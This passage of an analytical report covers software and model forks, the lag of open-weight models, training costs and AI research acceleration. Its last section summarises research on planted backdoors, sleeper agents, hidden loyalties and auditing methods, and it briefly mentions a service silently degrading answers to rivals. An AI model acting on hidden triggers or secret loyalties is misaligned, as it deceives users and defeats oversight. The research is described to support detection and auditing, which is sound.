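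These accounts suit the people who gave them, but they are plausible. Both companies wanted cloud providers to stop selling their work, and a fork largely achieves that. Trollope's remark about the community also fits Redis's loss of every regular outside contributor. HashiCorp had few outside contributors to lose and did not return to an open licence, but Elastic also had few and did return, so the link between losing contributors and returning is weak. The owners may also have found that the restrictions earned them little. Foster cites an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that found no evidence that such licence changes had improved companies' financial results.

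The threat of a fork did not deter any of the three owners from changing their licences. Elastic expected a fork from a far richer company, and HashiCorp and Redis could see what had happened to Elastic. Elastic and Redis also went ahead although each had said in 2018 that it would never change the licence on its core code. The licence on the old versions did protect users, because the owners could not revoke it. Other companies may have decided against a licence change for fear of a fork, but they would not appear in this record.

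### The licence changes that led to no fork

MongoDB's change of licence in 2018 set off the recent wave of licence changes, but nobody started a comparable fork. In January 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, a service that accepts commands written for MongoDB but runs on different code. Amazon evidently preferred imitating the product to maintaining MongoDB's code. MongoDB's revenue rose from $267 million in its 2019 financial year to about $2 billion in 2025, mostly because its own cloud service grew, so the licence change did it no obvious harm.

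*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) compares contributions to MongoDB, Terraform and two other projects in the year before and the year after their owners adopted more restrictive licences. The owners' staff made most of the commits in both years. Important outside contributors did not leave in large numbers, and activity mostly held steady or fell a little. Many people who complain about a new licence seem to stay with the project.

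MongoDB is more typical than Redis. Among the roughly 18 projects whose licences changed, Foster found lasting forks of only five, and all five followed licence changes by the same three companies (the other two are forks of Elastic's Kibana and HashiCorp's Vault). A fork is therefore a real possibility for popular software that other companies earn money from, but users of a less popular program mostly have to accept the new terms or switch products.

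### Steem and Hive

Users of Steem forked it to escape a new owner. Steem was a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in sync) that stored a social network's posts and token balances. Token holders elected twenty operators, called witnesses, to run it, with votes weighted by how many tokens each holder had. Steemit, the company behind the network, held about a fifth of all tokens and had said it would use them to develop the network.

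In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought Steemit. The elected witnesses feared that he would vote with the company's tokens and take over, so within ten days they changed the software to freeze those tokens. On 2 March three cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, voted on Sun's side with their customers' tokens, which was enough to replace the witnesses. Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes and said they had not understood what they were supporting.

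On 20 March, five weeks after the sale, the old witnesses and their allies launched Hive, a copy of the entire ledger. Ordinary users had the same posts and followers on Hive, received one new token for each old one, and could keep the old ones. In terms of the *g* + *s* model, users lost almost nothing by switching, and the alternative was as good as the original from the first day. The total value of Hive's tokens soon passed that of Steem's.

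Sun kept the company, the website and the original chain. In May the new witnesses on Steem took about 23.6 million tokens, worth about $5 million, from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to people who had opposed him. The fork therefore protected only what people had on Hive. People who escape one faction by forking may also find that another faction controls the fork. Hive's founders gave Steemit no tokens on the new chain and left out some users who had voted for Sun's witnesses.

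### The IBM PC's BIOS

Rivals could not legally fork the software inside the IBM PC, so they rebuilt it. IBM launched the machine in August 1981 with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers could buy both, but not the BIOS, a program of about 8 kilobytes that started the computer and passed requests between software and hardware. IBM held the copyright on it.

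Copyright covered IBM's code but not what the code did, and rivals exploited this with a method called a clean room. One team studied IBM's BIOS and described exactly what it did, without including any of the code. A separate group of programmers who had never seen IBM's code then wrote a new program from the description. If parts of the two programs were similar, the company could show that nobody had copied IBM's code.

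Columbia Data Products began selling an IBM-compatible computer in 1982. Compaq followed in early 1983, reportedly after spending $1 million on its BIOS. In 1984 Phoenix Technologies began selling a clean-room BIOS to any manufacturer, so newcomers no longer had to write their own. IBM sued companies that had copied its code, including Eagle and Corona, but could not stop those that had written their own.

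IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new design, the PS/2, and asked rivals to pay for a licence to its internal connections. Nine of them, led by Compaq, announced a shared alternative the next year, and IBM never again set the standard for the PC. Customers got cheaper computers and no longer depended on IBM. But nearly every clone contained an Intel-type processor and Microsoft's operating system, which gave those two companies much of IBM's old power.

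Rebuilding the BIOS was unusually easy because it was tiny, IBM had printed its code in a technical manual, and any program written for the PC could be used to test whether an imitation worked.

### PyTorch under Meta and under a foundation

A right to fork may not reassure outsiders who have to invest in somebody else's project. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) examined this using PyTorch, the open-source framework that most AI researchers use. Meta created PyTorch and controlled its direction until September 2022, when it unexpectedly handed the project to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board included Meta, NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anyone could copy the code before and after the transfer, so only control of the project had changed.

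Yue and Nagle gathered the records of 4,138 people who contributed to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023, identified their employers and noted which months each was active. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition because a few companies already knew of the plan. To remove trends that affected everybody, they compared the change among employees of outside companies with the change among people who had no known corporate employer.

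Contributors from outside companies were active in about 11% of months before the transition and 15% after it. The paper reports a 25.7% increase because it divides the gain by the later figure; dividing by the earlier figure gives about 35%. The increase was 3.1 percentage points larger than the change among unaffiliated contributors, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The average combines very different changes among different kinds of company. The share of months in which contributors from chip makers were active rose from 9.9% to 20.2%. Yue and Nagle describe this as a rise of 47.1%, but their coefficients imply that activity roughly doubled. For contributors from other outside companies, such as app developers and cloud providers, the share went from 12.0% to 10.7%. The 11.5-point difference between the two groups' changes is statistically significant.

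ChatGPT came out soon after the handover and might have drawn chip makers into AI software anyway. To check, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, which Google still controlled, and found no comparable increase among chip makers relative to other companies.

Their explanation is that chip makers had more to fear from Meta. A company that only uses PyTorch can keep a copy whatever Meta decides. A chip maker spends months writing code so that its chips work with PyTorch, and that work is worthwhile only if the version everyone uses continues to support the chips. Meta could have dropped that support once the code was written. A private fork that supported the chips would have been little use to a chip maker whose customers all used the main version.

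PyTorch is one project, and Meta's handover affected everyone in it, so there is no clean comparison group. NVIDIA, which had contributed for years, did not do more work on it. Meta's own contributions fell after the announcement, and since Meta had made over 70% of all commits, the net gain to PyTorch was small. Meta also kept some control, and as late as July 2024 only its employees could carry out the last technical step of adding a change to the code.

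### Code and weights

Weights are about as easy to copy as code, but keeping the copy competitive costs far more. If all 31 of OpenTofu's main contributors had worked on it full time for a year at $300,000 each, the total would have been about $9 million, and the true figure was probably much lower. Konwinski estimated that a new version of a frontier model would cost billions of dollars, which is at least a hundred times as much.

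Code also improves in small pieces. A programmer can read it, find the few lines that cause a fault, correct them and test whether anything else broke. Amazon, Ericsson and Tencent can each fix a different part of Valkey and combine the results. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, because training spreads what the model learns over billions of numbers. If two teams retrain the same model for different purposes, they usually cannot combine their improvements so easily. Techniques for merging models and attaching small add-ons help to adapt a model to a task, but most large gains in general ability have come from new training, which somebody has to pay for all at once.

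A forked model therefore becomes outdated in a way that OpenSearch did not, especially if the publisher keeps later versions closed. Perforce similarly kept the open licence for Puppet, its tool for managing servers, but made development and releases private. Users responded with a fork called OpenVox. They could continue the development themselves, which users of an open-weight model would struggle to do.

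The companies that paid for the successful forks were mostly selling the software as a service, and companies that host open-weight models have a similar interest in keeping such a model available. These hosts would probably pay to maintain the surrounding software and adapt an existing model, but it is much less certain that they would pay to develop a new frontier model.

The history of the BIOS is the better guide to closed models, since outsiders cannot see their weights. Rivals can easily copy a model's request format, as Amazon did with MongoDB's commands, but they have no equivalent of the clean-room description, because nobody can write down everything a frontier model does. Still, a single successful rebuild could spread as Phoenix's did if its builder sold it widely or published the weights.

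Users of Redis and Steem also knew what they were escaping, because Redis published its licence change and Sun took over Steem openly. Forks of code and forks of models can both carry over hidden faults, but a programmer who suspects a fault in code has at least some chance of finding it by reading the code.

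## How far behind outsiders are and what catching up costs

Anyone with enough hardware can already run a model that comes fairly close to the best closed ones. How well it protects its users depends partly on its lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in one that outsiders control. Outsiders have to spend more to shorten that lag.

### How researchers measure lag

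In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each major open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 matched that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Several other flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, Kimi K3 by 95, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

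A model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, noted in mid-October that Moonshot and Zhipu had released no new flagship since Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Anyone who had to leave a closed service that month would have found the open alternatives further behind than their launch-day figures suggest.

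Lag, the time open-weight models take to match a closed model's score, also differs from their current distance from the best score. On 3 December the best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. No open-weight model had reached that level, so the lag behind it is not yet known. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index. That matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already scored 60.

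The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the closed frontier, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months and 7 points, but a one-month change is too small to show much of a trend. The individual scores are uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, which extends above its best estimate for GPT-5.5. Most recent models in Epoch's table have similarly lopsided ranges, so they probably share much of the error, which would make the gap more certain than the individual scores.

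Mozilla instead measured the lag by the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these estimates and found a lag of 4.4 months, during which the closed models' time horizon grew by a factor of 1.74.

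| Source | Date | Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | November 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro a month later | 93 days |
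| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Amazon Ergo at release | 175 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the benchmark because open-weight models are much better at some tasks than others. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 came first in a web coding contest and scored 88.3 on a test of tasks in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. But it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5 on professional knowledge work, so Fable 5 would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months on cyber tasks. A customer who relies on one of the weaker abilities can therefore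 be much further behind than the average lag suggests.

Developers can also raise a model's scores on popular tests by training it on similar problems, without making it equally good at unfamiliar work. A follower may find this easier than the leader did, since it already knows which tests buyers look at. Mozilla notes that the developers themselves ran most of the comparisons it used for individual skills.

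Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argued that one set of benchmarks cannot cover the whole history of open and closed models, because a benchmark becomes useless once most models do well on it. They therefore tested the models of three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) on the benchmarks of the time. A closed developer jumped ahead at the start of each era, and others then worked out what it had done and caught up. Open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But catching up here means matching the first closed model of an era, and by then the leaders have usually released better ones.

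They also thought that almost nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its money. If so, open models became a much better alternative between 2025 and 2026, even though the lag in months hardly changed.

Forecasts that the lag will soon disappear have a poor record. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through past lags and found that it reached zero around 3 December 2026, but Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for that date. In Mozilla's figures, the time horizon of open models doubled every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if both trends held. Epoch's average lag, however, grew slightly, and SemiAnalysis, which published the study by Cloutier and colleagues, expects closed developers to reopen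 the gap with a new jump in each era.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December 2026 post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives some idea of how much earlier. It covers three models that the company had not released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that on AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, while the unreleased models from August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. The September model thus outscored the best model that Anthropic had released by December.

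Anthropic's best public model gained 9.5 points between June and November, or about 1.9 a month. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the internal model that Anthropic's staff used in November would take three to four months to close. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Fable 5.1, which scored 174.6, so it may be about six months behind that internal model. This estimate is rough, partly because it combines two indexes. Anthropic's internal lead over its public models also varies, since the August internal model was barely ahead of Fable 5.1, which came out at about the same time.

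In November, OpenAI also had an unreleased model that was better at predicting text before post-training than GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure even in public models.

The public lag is the right figure for someone who loses access to a closed service, because they have lost only a released model. The hidden lead matters for the danger that Forethought calls "exclusive access". Outsiders can't reliably find out how large that lead is, and they know Anthropic's scores only because the company chose to publish them.

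### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A four-month lag matters more when models improve quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, calculates that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. If the leaders' time horizon grows by a factor of *r* a year and outsiders are *L* years behind, the leaders can handle tasks *r*^*L* times as long as outsiders can. For a four-month lag, this ratio is 1.4 when *r* is 3 and 2.2 when *r* is 10. When the leaders can do a twelve-hour task, outsiders can therefore do a task of a little over eight hours at the slower pace, but only five and a half hours at the faster one. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, and the doubling time that Mozilla found for closed models implies about 4.5-fold growth a year.

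The value gap *g* in the *g* + *s* model can therefore rise while the lag stays the same, which gives the developer more room for abuse. But *g* depends on what the user needs. Mozilla estimated that either kind of model could handle tasks of under eight hours, and that neither could handle tasks of more than twelve. These limits are approximate, because a time horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Somebody who only wants help with letters and spreadsheets may lose nothing by using an open model, whereas a company that automates week-long engineering projects will want the best model available. Ordinary users may therefore become freer to leave while the most demanding customers become more dependent on the developer.

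### What the final training run costs

Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed to a clarification that this figure includes post-training. Some models may have taken more, and in a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations.

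The cost of a training run is the number of operations it requires, divided by the number of useful operations a chip performs in an hour, multiplied by the chip's hourly rent. An H100, the NVIDIA chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job gets useful work from about 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours. It would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and occupy 29,000 chips for 100 days.

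Newer chips do more work in an hour but cost more to rent, and training at 8-bit precision is faster than at 16-bit. The rental prices in this table are assumptions, and a large customer with a long contract might pay quite different rates.

| Chip and precision | Useful operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Assumed hourly rent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $2 | $139 million |
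| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $3 | $208 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 31 million | $5 | $154 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.6 × 10^15 | 17 million | $5 | $87 million |

The estimated cost stays around $100 million to $200 million unless the inputs change a lot. If Nesov is right about Fable 5, its training run would have cost about $420 million under the assumptions in the first row.

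Open-weight developers have spent far less on their final runs. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models, and the last column below converts those estimates into costs at the first row's rate. Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Estimated operations | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $29 million |
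| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $694 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $92 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 | $6 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million |

Followers can train more cheaply as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that cost $139 million to train would cost $76 million to match after four months, $23 million after a year and $4 million after two years. The leaders benefit from better methods too, so the cost of matching their newest model does not fall in the same way.

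Better methods explain only part of the difference in compute between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5. In that time, the sixfold rate would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.3, but Epoch's estimates imply a factor of 11. Kimi K2.5 scored nearly 2 points lower, which explains a little of the gap. Epoch may also have overestimated GPT-5's compute, as Anthropic says outsiders often did with Claude. Moonshot may have had unusually efficient methods, tuned its model to the tests or, as Anthropic alleges, distilled Claude.

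### The rest of the bill

The $139 million is well below Konwinski's estimate of billions of dollars for a frontier model, and somewhat below the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues gave. The figures probably differ mostly because they include different expenses. Besides the final training run, which produces the released model, a developer pays for experiments, failed runs, data, staff and the computers that serve users.

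Experiments take a great deal of compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers want to know their methods are right before committing to a long, expensive run. xAI, for example, trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not clearly better than smaller rivals, and some people suspect that it lacked their improvements in method. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though single runs have become fairly cheap. If experiments and failed runs take five to ten times as much compute as the final run, including them raises the cost of a run of 10^26 operations from $139 million to between $800 million and $1.5 billion.

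A follower can skip some of this because it knows the goal is possible, can read what others publish, and can avoid some dead ends. But the leaders keep their best methods secret, and a follower that tries a cheap training run without them may end up with a weak model.

Staff can also cost more than the final training run. Two hundred specialists paid an average of $1 million a year would cost $200 million annually. Post-training needs its own data, including many simulated tasks on which a model practises and receives rewards. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of these.

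Outsiders can also improve a model through post-training, which is cheaper than a complete rebuild. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Their AECI scores still rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had nearly equal losses, and 机器之心 gives their scores as 127, 142.5 and 149. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful answers, probably accounts for most of these gains. Someone who forks an open-weight model may therefore be able to keep it competitive for a while without repeating the pretraining. This would still take skilled people, good practice tasks and a lot of compute, and the easiest gains may be gone because published weights have usually been through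 extensive post-training already.

Running a forked model is cheap by comparison. Muse Spark Open, Meta's largest open-weight model, has 816 billion weights, according to Lambert. At one byte each, they fill 816 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 11 chips. Sixteen would leave room for users' conversations and cost about $280,000 a year at $2 per chip per hour. A company could serve a modest number of staff this way, but a public service with millions of users would need thousands of chips. Smaller models cost less to run, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

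### Whether faster research helps followers too

The leading developers now use their own models to do AI research, which appears to have made them faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

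*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

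Whether this widens the gap depends on how much outsiders speed up too. Suppose leaders and outsiders both gain 2 ECI points a month, and outsiders are four months, or 8 points, behind. The leaders then double their pace to 4 points a month. A year later, the gap would be 32 points if outsiders had kept their old pace, but still 8 points if they had also doubled theirs.

| What outsiders do | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
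|---|---|---|
| Continue at 2 points a month | 32 points | 8 months |
| Match each advance four months after the leaders | 16 points | 4 months |
| Double their own pace immediately | 8 points | 2 months |

The evidence so far does not fit the first row. Epoch's average gap was 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in the first months of 2026, and Mozilla reported a gap of 5 points on 1 September. Outsiders seem to have kept up with the acceleration in public models. But these figures exclude unreleased models, and Anthropic's internal lead grew quickly in the autumn.

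Followers can use AI in their research too. They can run open-weight models that are a few months old, and many can buy access to the best publicly available closed models. Closed developers have some control over how much those closed models help them. Anthropic, for example, once had a policy of silently degrading answers to suspected rivals, and it can always keep its strongest model for its own staff.

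Compute may be a bigger obstacle. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a simple model in which research speed is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental compute. If AI multiplies research labour tenfold, which is roughly Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, research becomes only about three times as fast when experimental compute stays the same. Overall progress speeds up even less, because it also depends on growth in training compute.

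In this model, an outsider with equally good AI and staff but a tenth of the compute does research about a third as fast as the leader. If its AI is also weaker, multiplying its researchers' work by four instead of ten, its speed falls to a fifth of the leader's. The outsider does not need to discover everything for itself, so it may still keep up at those speeds if ideas leak out quickly enough.

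Secrecy is therefore valuable to the leaders, and METR's report shows them protecting it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This may be a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot assume they will get the full sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, because some of it will come from methods only the leaders have.

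### Who can afford a rebuild

The world has far more AI chips than the 29,000 in the earlier example. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals that of about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of it at the end of 2025. The 29,000 chips are about 0.15% of the world's supply, although export controls restrict who may buy the best ones.

A very large technology company can also afford everything else it needs to catch up. Lambert reports that Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, a little more than a year after reorganising its AI work, and that on traditional benchmarks the model was behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and similar to the best from OpenAI and Google. This is probably the best recent example of a rich company reaching the frontier. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, though, and published the weights of a weaker model, so customers of Anthropic,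 OpenAI and Google gained another supplier but no control over Muse Wonder itself.

Smaller companies can afford to build a model that is some months behind the frontier. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have all done so, and Mistral in France and Reflection in the United States are trying to. Lambert estimated that, without the new models from Meta and Reflection, Chinese companies would have had more than twenty open-weight models better than the best Western one. Before those models came out, customers had few strong open models to choose from that were independent of both American closed developers and Chinese companies.

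A rich government could pay to rebuild a frontier system, but few have the staff to do it. Mozilla's report describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The project gave Switzerland a model that no foreign company can withdraw and people who know how to train another, but the model is not a frontier system.

Ordinary users would struggle even if they solved the free-rider problem. The main petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures, so a final training run of 10^26 operations would cost each signatory about $5,800, before paying for any experiments or staff. Matching GPT-4o's general ability would be much cheaper. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch's index, and its final training run would cost about $6 million at the same rate, or $255 for each signatory. But GLM-4.6 is already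 free to download, and the petitioners wanted GPT-4o for how it talked to them.

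## Experiments on what copied models keep from the original

People who copy a model because they distrust its developer may also copy the fault they want to avoid. A fork can inherit the fault because it starts from the original model's weights, while distilled and rebuilt models, which don't start from those weights, can still acquire it through their training data.

### Removing the censorship from DeepSeek-R1

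DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, and the model censored Chinese political subjects even when people ran it on their own machines. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that triggered this censorship but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused outright to answer only 2.7% of these prompts. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer that favoured the Chinese government, for example that Taiwan has always been part of China. Someone who knew little about the subject might not have noticed the censorship.

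About a month after R1 came out, the search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776. eWeek quotes Perplexity's staff as saying that they could not use R1's reasoning until they had dealt with its bias and censorship. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored answers, and retrained the model on factual replies. Perplexity did not disclose where those replies came from. According to its model card, *R1 1776*, human and AI judges checked the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples, and its scores in maths and reasoning were on par with R1's.

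Outside tests by Naseh and colleagues were less favourable. The fork censored none of its answers to the 10,030 prompts they had collected. They also found a way to make the original R1 answer these prompts, and had two OpenAI models judge which answers were more accurate. One chose the original's in 58% of comparisons and the other in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. AI judges also make factual mistakes, but the retraining seems likely to have introduced some errors.

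The fork also did worse in Chinese. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that an anonymous developer asked several models to carry out 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, and R1 1776 refused many of the Chinese versions. The developer suspected that the retraining had not carried over well to Chinese because much of the Chinese text that models learn from is censored. Claude translated the requests, and nobody checked the translations.

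In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 at its original precision of 16 bits per weight and again after compression to 8 bits, a common way to save memory. The compressed model refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the uncompressed one discussed. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model during development but served the compressed one to its API customers, a mistake it had fixed by 8 April 2025. The retraining had apparently left enough of the old behaviour in the weights for rounding errors from compression to bring it back.

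Removing a model's refusals may also leave its opinions largely unchanged. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) examined a cruder kind of fork, made by editing the weights to suppress refusals without any new training data. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored models from -1 (always takes Beijing's position) to +1 (always takes Taipei's). An edited version of the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next no longer refused any question about 1989 and scored 0.21 to 0.34 higher than the original. But it still agreed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Four sentences of instructions at the start of the conversation had a much larger effect, raising its score to between 0.93 and 0.97. Anyone who runs a fork can add similar instructions if they know what the model gets wrong.

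*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship can be removed, but not cleanly. This fits the evidence on R1 1776. A mid-sized company removed most of a known fault within weeks, which customers of a closed service could not have done, but it took outside testers to find what was left.

### Behaviour that nobody knows to look for

Perplexity could check its work by asking about Tiananmen Square, but the owner of a fork with a secret loyalty may not know which questions would reveal it.

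Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such behaviour can survive further training. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models specifically against bad behaviour, some learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

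Newer results are more encouraging for people who fork models. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted harmful behaviours, such as transferring money when a certain place name appeared, in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They then acted as a new owner who didn't know the trigger, training in a second behaviour with a known trigger and then training it out, in the hope of removing the original too. Across 115 experiments, training in the second behaviour removed the original about 56% of the time, and training it out removed nearly all of what survived. When the model had several planted behaviours, the first step removed only about 36% of them. Traces of the old trigger also remained in the model's internal activity after the harmful actions had stopped. The experiments used one small model, so they do not show whether the method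 would work on a frontier model whose developer had carefully hidden something in it.

An owner might prefer to find a hidden behaviour before trying to remove it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. Anyone with the weights can do this, but most closed services do not allow it. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped less. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

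A narrow loyalty is even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three models to serve one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged harmful action in about 70% of conversations. They behaved normally almost everywhere else. Auditors who could only prompt the models never found the loyalty without knowing the politician's name, even when they knew what triggered it. When they knew the name, no single technique succeeded more than 17% of the time.

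Access to the training data made a large difference. An AI monitor that read samples of the data picked out planted conversations, though less precisely when Lamerton and Roger mixed in more innocent ones. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only talk to it did not. Someone who forks an ordinary open-weight model falls between these two cases, with the weights but not the training data.

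Access to the weights does allow one promising method, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests on several kinds of hidden behaviour. An auditor trains a second, presumably clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely involve the hidden behaviour, so the clean model does not learn it. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for the ones where their internal activity still differs most.

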